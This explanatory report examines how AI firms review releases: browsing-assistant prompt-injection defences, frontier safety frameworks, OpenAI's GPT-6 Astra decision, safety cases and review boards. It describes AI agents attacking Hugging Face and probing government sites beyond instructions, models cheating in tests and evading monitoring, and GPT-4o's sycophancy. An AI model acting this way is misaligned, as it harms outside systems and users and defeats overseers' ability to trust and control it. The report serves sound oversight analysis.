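The model first appeared in MAI Playground, a public website for trying out Microsoft's models. Before offering it to outside developers through the Foundry platform, Microsoft ran further tests and added stricter filters for pictures involving children. In Bing Image Creator, product teams used hidden instructions to steer the model towards more cautious pictures in doubtful cases, so the system did not always have to refuse. Microsoft says assessment teams examined the results at every release checkpoint.

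### How the threat model changes for a browsing assistant

A browsing assistant acts on its own output, whereas a person can look at a generated picture before doing anything with it. Browse with Copilot, a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser, clicks, types and moves between web pages to carry out a request. Google's Gemini in Chrome does the same.

Reviewers of an image generator worry mainly about the person who writes the prompt, but with a browsing assistant that person is also a likely victim, because anyone who can put text on a page the assistant reads may be able to attack it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, embedded third-party content, and user reviews as possible sources of prompt injection. In an example from Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, a user asks the assistant to order the ingredients for a recipe, and hidden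 text on the recipe page tells it to visit another site and collect sensitive information instead. The recipe site's owner may also be innocent, since the text could have come from a reader's comment.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading what a user sees on another. A recipe page, for example, cannot read the user's email. But an assistant has to carry information between sites to do tasks such as adding a recipe's ingredients to a shopping basket. An attacker who takes control of the assistant may therefore get around one of the main protections of the web.

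### Limits on access

Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) explains how the company prepared the first preview. Its engineers assumed that any web page might contain hostile instructions. A second model checked for signs that the assistant had strayed from its task, and if it found any, the user had to decide whether the assistant should continue. To limit the damage if this check failed, the engineers restricted what the assistant could do. By default, it could visit only sites on a curated list unless the user approved another. It could not download files, open other programs, change the browser's settings or use saved passwords.

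Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against prompt injection into deterministic and probabilistic. A deterministic defence, such as a block on saved passwords, works the same way every time, so reviewers can check it with an ordinary software test. A probabilistic defence, such as a model that looks for hidden instructions, catches some attacks and misses others, so reviewers need to run many trials to estimate its failure rate.

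A deterministic block can still leave a gap. Copilot cannot read saved passwords, but it can use cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. If a user is already signed in to a site that Copilot may visit, Copilot is signed in too. Reviewers who check only the password block would miss this access.

The list of approved sites has a similar weakness. In the recommended setting, Copilot can work on popular, commonly trusted sites without asking. But these sites may carry thousands of comments from strangers, whom users have no reason to trust just because they trust the site's owner. Google's testers prioritize attacks through social media posts and advertisements because these can reach many people.

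Google also limits which sites the assistant can use for each task. Parker describes a design with two lists, one of sites Gemini may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. For the recipe, Gemini could read the recipe page and fill a basket on the grocer's site, but it could not access the user's bank. The first version had only the second list. The separate model that checks Gemini's actions receives a description of each proposed action but never the unfiltered web page. This keeps hidden text on the page from reaching it directly, but also gives it less context for its decision.

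### Human approval

Both companies ask for human approval when a mistake would be hard to undo. Copilot asks for the user's attention before it buys something, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. This helps only if users understand what they are approving and don't have to approve so much that they stop reading. Approving payments also doesn't prevent data theft, because an assistant can reveal private information without buying anything, so reviewers need to limit its access as well.

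Reviewers also need to know what enforces the user's approval of a payment. Google calls this confirmation mandatory. Parker, writing two months earlier, said more cautiously that before a purchase the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. If the browser blocks the payment until the user clicks, an attacker who controls the model still cannot pay. But a successful attack might also make the model continue with the payment if the only safeguard is for the model itself to detect the payment and stop.

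To test the defences together, Google built a system that creates malicious websites in an isolated environment. Security researchers wrote the first attacks, and language models produce variations on them. Whenever engineers change the product, they check how many attacks succeed, but Google does not publish the rate. Even if 2,000 test attacks all failed, the rule of three's upper bound of 0.15 per cent would apply only to attacks of the same kind. Real attackers look for other kinds, and can use any that works against all users.

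Microsoft released its assistant in October 2025 as an optional preview for a small group of users and researchers, while two of its defences were still in testing. It has since begun offering the feature to paying subscribers in the United States, but still calls it experimental and advises new users to keep it away from banking, medical records and government ID numbers. Users are also supposed to monitor it closely, which leaves them with part of the residual risk.

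### What a review should leave behind

Someone who did not attend a review should be able to learn from its file what the company knew, what it decided and who was responsible. The table lists what the file should contain and compares this with what Microsoft has published about MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's internal records may contain more.

| Document | What it should record | Public record for MAI-Image-2 |
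|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might attack or misuse the tool, how, and who would suffer | Three main risks, but not the red team's eight categories |
| Test results | The version tested, the safeguards in use, the source of the prompts, and the numbers of trials and failures | More than 2,000 images reviewed, but no count of failures |
| Accepted residual risk | Known weaknesses, and why the company tolerates them | A "low" risk rating, and remaining weaknesses that take effort to exploit |
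| Decision-maker | The person who approved the release, and any objections | "Assessment teams", with no names or roles |
| Conditions of release | Who may use the tool, where, and with which safeguards | The first products to offer it, and the types of filter |
| Triggers for a new review | Changes or events that reopen the decision | A promise to update the documents for new forms of release |

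A rating of "low" is a poor record of residual risk because nobody can later prove it wrong. A better entry would give the number of failures and the upper bound, describe the attacks that still work, and state how many incidents the company will tolerate before it withdraws the tool. The person who accepts that risk should sign the entry by name. If the entry names only a team, each member can believe somebody else made the decision.

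The most obvious reason to test a tool again is that it has changed. Microsoft (2026) says it updates its evaluations of the consumer version of Copilot each time the product or its safeguards change. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2e Model Card*, which covers a faster variant of the image generator MAI-Image-2, gives no separate safety results and refers readers to the original model's evaluation. Relying on that evaluation is sound only if the changes that made the model faster did not affect which pictures it produces, which Microsoft could check by repeating the old tests.

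A later model, MAI-Image-2.6, needed tests beyond the old ones because it can edit pictures that users upload. Users can start from a photograph of a classmate or colleague, so the threat model has to include victims who never used the tool. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports safety results "broadly consistent with the prior model version" but gives no separate result for editing.

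For a browsing assistant, the triggers for a new review should include any new permission, such as access to saved passwords, and any setting that lets the assistant do more without asking. They should also include events outside the company. If a researcher publishes an attack that gets past the defences, the tests used to approve the assistant no longer reflect the danger, even if its code hasn't changed.

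## How do companies decide whether to release their most capable models?

Image generators can badly hurt individual people, but the most capable general-purpose models might help someone shut down a power grid. The companies that build these models have therefore added frontier safety frameworks to their ordinary reviews. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its most advanced models for severe risks and acting on the results. Ideally, the company writes the plan before it has a finished model to sell or a launch date to meet.

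Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### From a named risk to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from the outcomes the company wants to prevent: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company then works out which model abilities could lead to them. It tracks three areas, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI lists as research topics the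 dangers it understands less well, such as models that copy themselves to other computers or deliberately do badly in tests.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds for each tracked area. A model reaches High if it could amplify an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented one. In biology, for example, a model would be High if it helped a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it helped an expert develop a dangerous new one.

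Testers then have to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may only have been given poor instructions or the wrong tools. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the intention to avoid such underestimates as a common feature of the policies. A cautious company acts when it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof.

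OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High capability level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A model that can break into well-protected computers might do so while the company is still training it, or someone might steal it.

The last step is to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from several parts of the company can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

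The decision to release a model depends heavily on what counts as "good enough" safeguards. OpenAI's rule says they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without giving a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". As with Microsoft's image filters, tests can measure a failure rate, but the leadership has to decide whether it is low enough.

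### How three companies' rules compare

All three leading American developers have revised their frameworks, and Anthropic has changed its own the most. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer contains that promise in its original form. Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

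Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the fifth version in less than five months. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans follow in a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports, with rules on what the company may redact and how outsiders review the reports. The older scheme, which tied safeguards to each "AI Safety Level", now appears only in the notes of an appendix.

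The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps closer to the original idea of thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. They also cover a model's power to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, a risk that OpenAI does not track separately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version compared | April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 | September 2025 |
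| Severe risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and automated AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | AI Safety Levels at first, with more weight on risk reports since February 2026 | Critical capability levels |
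| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviewers | AGI Futures Council, on long-term risks |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Launch Review forum, for model releases |
| Who stands above the decision | The board, which can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which hear of it before release (2025 rules) | No body named in the framework |
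| What the company publishes | A system card, describing each major model and its tests | Risk reports, with redactions | Model cards and reports on severe risks |
| When it may relax its rules | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Some commitments depend on competitors | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |

The OpenAI board's power to reverse a decision is the clearest route of appeal in the three frameworks. This power is of limited use to an engineer who thinks a release is dangerous, because the board must first learn of the objection.

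All three companies leave themselves room to respond to less careful rivals. The argument for this is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the world still faces the dangerous models, and the developer that cared most about safety has less influence over how the industry builds them. But if every company makes this argument, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI limits its exception by promising to publicly announce any change it makes in response to a rival, to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

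OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance. It applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act and uses legal thresholds for training compute. The *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so finding out which rules apply to a model requires reading both.

### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply the highest level of its framework for the first time in August 2026. Tests of an unreleased model called Astra had shown large advances in cybersecurity, and on 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

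A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had no time to fix it.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

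OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

OpenAI was already dealing with a separate problem that did not involve Astra. In July, AI agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued.

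The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in the framework. The thresholds measure what a model can do, but the incident also depended on the agents' tendency to attack an outside company when nobody had told them to. A model rated High might cause more damage than one rated Critical if it is more inclined to ignore its limits. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

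According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause was unnecessary because its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. That claim is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic had also found signs that its models had breached real-world systems during tests.

Critics could fairly ask why OpenAI did not stop work on Astra altogether. The 2025 framework directs the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, some training and testing of Astra continued while OpenAI was still working out and installing such safeguards. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, though, and it allowed only work that met the new security requirements. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

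#### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

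Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. In each, it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

These examples do not quite match the first condition, which requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI does not give the total number of systems or say which of the two conditions it considered met. But if OpenAI rated the model too high, the mistake would have been fairly harmless, since the higher rating meant more safeguards and a later release.

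#### The evidence for release

On the same day, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". To reach that conclusion, it had to consider both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful action by itself.

Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for Sol. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

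1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and the prompts in such tests are much harder to refuse than ordinary ones. The calculation still shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. The company added filters, stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky, and a team that responds to new attacks around the clock.

To see how the model tends to behave, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. The announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot estimate how high Astra's true rate might be.

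A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main public record of the tests, to explain how this test related to Astra's training. The revision also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. The company took this seriously but gave more weight to the tests in which Astra broke fewer rules than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, if a model is better at hiding misbehaviour, a fall in warnings is weaker evidence that it behaves better.

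#### The decision

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced that the model might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI planned for people who defend computer systems to get access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

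The restrictions depend on filters and account checks that attackers will try to defeat, so they lower the risk from a Critical model, but not to the level of a weaker one.

None of OpenAI's four announcements about Astra names the person who approved the release, reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or gives a failure rate that would have led the company to hold the model back. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that outsiders can check a company's answer to that question only if it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a means of stopping the system that someone has used or tested. OpenAI published dates and many numbers, and it stopped some of its training, but outsiders still cannot tell who accepted the residual risk or whether anyone objected.

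OpenAI was also reorganizing internally at the time. The Financial Times reported that it had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson responded in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts agree on much of the new structure and differ mainly over whether to call it a break-up.

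### Review before training continues

Interruptions continued after the Astra release. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. The incidents did not appear to involve nonpublic information. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) for the Associated Press.

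OpenAI's two general training pauses, in July and September, both followed incidents. The narrower restrictions on Astra followed a test result. A framework is supposed to work this way, because a company that waits for incidents relies on the early ones being mild.

The following Monday, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI describes the same rigour as an aspiration for AI, because models acquire new and complicated behaviour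 as they become more capable.

In a safety case, a team has to state a conclusion, such as that a training run will not cause severe harm, and explain why the evidence supports it. A checklist only records whether the team has taken certain steps, such as running a test. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for evidence at three levels: training that discourages the model from misbehaving, barriers that limit the damage if it does, and monitoring that lets staff intervene.

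How much protection these three levels provide together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a one in ten chance of failing during a run. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if a single cause, such as a sudden jump in the model's abilities, would defeat all three, the chance could be close to one in ten. A good safety case therefore has to show both that each safeguard works and that the safeguards do not share a weakness.

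#### Who can refuse

The guidelines give individuals more power than the 2025 framework did. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a second staff member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

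Giving each reviewer a veto is much stricter than deciding by majority vote. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous run. A majority would stop the run half the time, but at least one reviewer would object 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5^3). Vetoes would also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe runs, the company would stop about 3 per cent of them under majority rule and 27 per cent under individual vetoes. That increase is reasonable if wrongly stopping a run causes a delay of a few weeks and wrongly approving one could cause severe harm.

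In practice the gain would be smaller, because the reviewers read the same document and work for the same employer. The dissent report addresses the first problem by giving the reviewers a second account of the evidence. The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

Approval can also lapse if someone finds a new fault, such as a security hole, that could invalidate a safety case. OpenAI is then supposed to activate a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. The board's safety committee can see the cases, and auditors are supposed to have enough access to check them. When OpenAI published these rules, it was still putting them into practice and expected them to change within weeks, so they describe intentions more than an established procedure.

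#### Objections to safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes making safety cases the main way to control the speed of AI development. Westover expects this approach to fail even if outside auditors could force a company to halt until it answered their concerns, which would make it tougher than OpenAI's version in this respect.

One objection is that a rule that blocks only dangerous releases acts late, which leaves little room for error if a company is less able to stop than it expects. Danger can also arise without any release, for example if someone steals a company's research ideas. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they apply to training, but they would do little to prevent a thief from using a stolen training method elsewhere.

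The other objection is harder to answer. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, while under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Companies would then carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval.

OpenAI's own account of the difficulties supports part of this criticism. But companies will decide on the next training run with or without a safety case, and the people making those decisions already rely on judgement. A written argument with a dissent attached at least lets a later reader find the step that was wrong. The document does more harm than good if leaders treat it as proof of safety, and Westover gives good reasons to expect that they sometimes will.

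### Models used only inside the company

Pre-launch reviews can miss the risks of internal use, because a company can use a model for months without launching it. Staff may give the model access to tools, sensitive systems and internal networks, and OpenAI has described such internal use of frontier models as one of its highest-risk activities. Without a launch date, there may be no meeting at which someone has to approve the risk.

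OpenAI introduced such a point of approval for Astra. Before the company made the model widely available to its staff as a programming assistant, Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour, called "blocking" evaluations. A period of restricted use followed these tests. OpenAI says that its framework requires safeguards for internal use at this level of capability, and that the company paused any work on Astra that did not comply.

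By November, OpenAI had included this in its general description of how it manages risk. *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company's main concern is containing the model. Before and during internal use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Protecting against misuse by the public becomes a concern at external deployment. The release decision is therefore the last of several, and a problem reviewers find at that point may already have affected the company's own systems.

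Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly extends the use of safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because these models could do harm even if they are not released to the public. The company already prepared safety cases before publicly launching models that had reached a critical capability level.

McKee proposes going further by putting a named person behind every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. This would cover a case that release reviews miss, in which an employee sets up an agent once and it continues to act for weeks. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If AI systems do more of the building, build time could fall quickly while checking time stays the same, and reviewers would have to approve work they had not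 had time to examine. For Astra, outsiders can work out only that 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI has not announced how long the model took to build.

Reviews of internal use also have to deal with models that are already running. A hesitant reviewer delays a release, but an internal model keeps working until someone stops it. OpenAI has changed this default for its most serious alerts. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

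## Do internal reviews catch problems and stop releases?

Researchers know a good deal about how company staff experience AI reviews, but very little about how much harm the reviews prevent. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of people who build or govern AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. It includes internal review, staff training and the design of testing tools.

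The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until no new papers turned up. They included only peer-reviewed work from before September 2025 that directly involved industry practitioners. They then sorted the findings into themes.

Most of these papers rely on what practitioners told researchers, with 106 using interviews and 28 using surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two included controlled experiments. An employee can tell an interviewer that a review was rushed, but not how many faults everyone missed as a result.

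Five of the nine authors who judged the evidence on review systems work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a large review system of its own. The authors' conclusions are often critical of the industry.

A bigger limitation is that most of the studies examined older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

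### What practitioners report

Reviews have become more regular. In early studies, developers often discovered bias in their systems by chance, or looked for it only after public complaints. Since 2023, more practitioners have described specialist staff, established procedures for fairness testing, and committees that check products against risk thresholds before release. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. A change in who took part cannot explain this result.

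Training has not kept up, and researchers found in more than 120 of the papers that even staff responsible for this work often lacked the expertise to do it well. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model. A review file can therefore contain many test results but little reliable information for the person who signs it.

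A similar number of papers report that organisations give reviewers little support. Product teams often set the reviewers' schedules and budgets, which leaves time for only superficial tests. Start-ups have even less time, because they may run out of money before they finish a thorough assessment.

More than 100 papers report that guidance and tools fit poorly with daily work. In a survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to apply guidelines from the big technology firms because these did not correspond to particular stages of development. Many tools also examine only a model's output, although the fault may lie in the training data's labels.

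These counts are of papers, so the share of companies with each problem could be higher or lower. Researchers who expect to hear about a lack of support will probably ask about it.

### Eight review boards

In an earlier study, *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) looked more closely at the committees that make decisions. They interviewed 17 technical staff from companies, government, universities and nonprofits in the summer of 2023. Eight worked at an organisation with an algorithm review board, an internal committee that oversees how the organisation develops and uses algorithms, including AI.

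| Board | What it reviews | Who decides | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Cases according to risk | The board only advises | None specified |
| Technology | Documentation | The board only advises | Undecided |
| Health 1 | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and issues caught before use |
| Health 2 | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Undecided |
| Health 3 | Everything | The two co-chairs | Tools registered, and the number and outcomes of reviews |
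| Health 4 | Whatever developers submit | The board only advises | None specified |
| Finance 1 | Everything, in more depth at higher risk | Consensus | Number of overdue findings |
| Finance 2 | Everything, in more depth at higher risk | Consensus | No public failures |

All five boards with the power to refuse a tool were in health or finance. The only board at a technology company could not stop anything, but one board is little evidence about the rest of the industry.

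A thorough review can be slow. One interviewee in finance said low-risk models were approved almost instantly, while complicated ones took two weeks to a month. In health, a tool that works with electronic patient records could take more than a year to pass review, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

Ten of the 17 interviewees said that building internal governance into existing procedures helps it work. A bank, for example, can have its existing financial risk department check algorithms, and the bank's staff are already used to waiting for that department's approval. Six interviewees mentioned support from senior managers, which tends to bring money and staff, and six mentioned developers who are open to the process.

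The most common obstacle, named by 13 interviewees, was tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven complained of added bureaucracy, and seven said tools were difficult to monitor after release. Six had trouble holding anyone responsible, especially where a board could only advise.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. Their evidence is mainly that practitioners used boards and preferred them to alternatives such as leaving the decision to one executive. No interviewee could say what result would count as success. The sample was also small and deliberately chosen, and only three interviewees discussed using generative AI.

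### Commercial pressure on reviewers

Reviewers can look like an expense even when they do their job well, because colleagues notice a delayed launch but not a prevented accident. Several of Hadley's interviewees worried about this, and one said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they did poorly on measures designed for programmers.

Reviewers can face pressure even when no executive orders anyone to ignore a danger. If the product team sets the launch date before the review begins, reviewers may have time to test only the most obvious risks. Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues examined met resistance from their leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Some feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

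Companies also have commercial reasons to review products carefully. A customer may refuse to buy a tool whose decisions nobody can explain, and a scandal can cost more than a delay. Two of Hadley's interviewees, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive, because they depended on their reputation with customers and patients. Practitioners also use existing or expected laws to persuade managers to pay for reviews.

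A company that mainly wants to protect its reputation may prefer a committee that looks impressive over one that delays products. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the committees and documents that regulators expect without changing what it releases. They point to American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and procedures. Courts treated these as evidence of good faith, even where the employers' practices stayed the same.

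### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

OpenAI noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, but released it anyway, finishing the rollout on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

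A week later, OpenAI explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The review had four main parts. Staff ran the model on standard sets of questions, experts talked with it, other tests checked for serious safety risks, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

OpenAI's new model did well on the standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but it had no release test for it and had not told the experts to look for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

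The A/B test was a poor way to settle that disagreement. Part of the update's training had rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI then used people's approval to help decide whether the model was ready, so any flattery the model had learned in training would improve its results.

The review failed first in testing, because nobody measured sycophancy, and then in the release decision. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly looked for harm caused by malicious users. The company used tests of other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop launches. The experts' concern did not fit any of the established reasons for blocking a release.

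Monitoring after release worked much better. By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. By 2026 it had behaviour tests that could block the release of GPT-6 Astra, but it has not published a case in which testers' concerns alone stopped a release.

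The software developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, comparing it to the reports engineers write after a service breaks down. Few companies have explained a failed review in so much detail. The longer statement is still the company's own account, however, and does not name the person who made the decision.

### Meta's chatbot rules

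Meta's reviewers approved rules for its chatbots that they should have rejected. The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots were allowed to say. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made the document public. The document permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It also let them write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and make false statements about real people if they added a disclaimer.

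Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the company's chatbot rules, according to the document that set them out. A simple oversight is hard to believe, because the rules described in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* limited how chatbots could describe children under 13. Somebody must have thought about the subject and decided what to allow.

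A mistake in a rulebook is more serious than a mistake in one test because testers compare all of a chatbot's answers with the rules. They would have marked a romantic conversation with a child as acceptable, and more tests, or more accurate ones, would not have changed that.

The case also weakens the assumption that a review is safe if enough professions take part. Meta has not explained the approval, which Senator Markey called "inexplicable" in his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*. One possibility is that each department checked only the part it understood, with lawyers looking for illegal content and engineers asking whether the rules were workable. Everyone could then have approved the document without anyone taking responsibility for whether it was decent.

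Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company removed the passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, but left other passages that Reuters had pointed out unchanged. Meta declined to share the new version.

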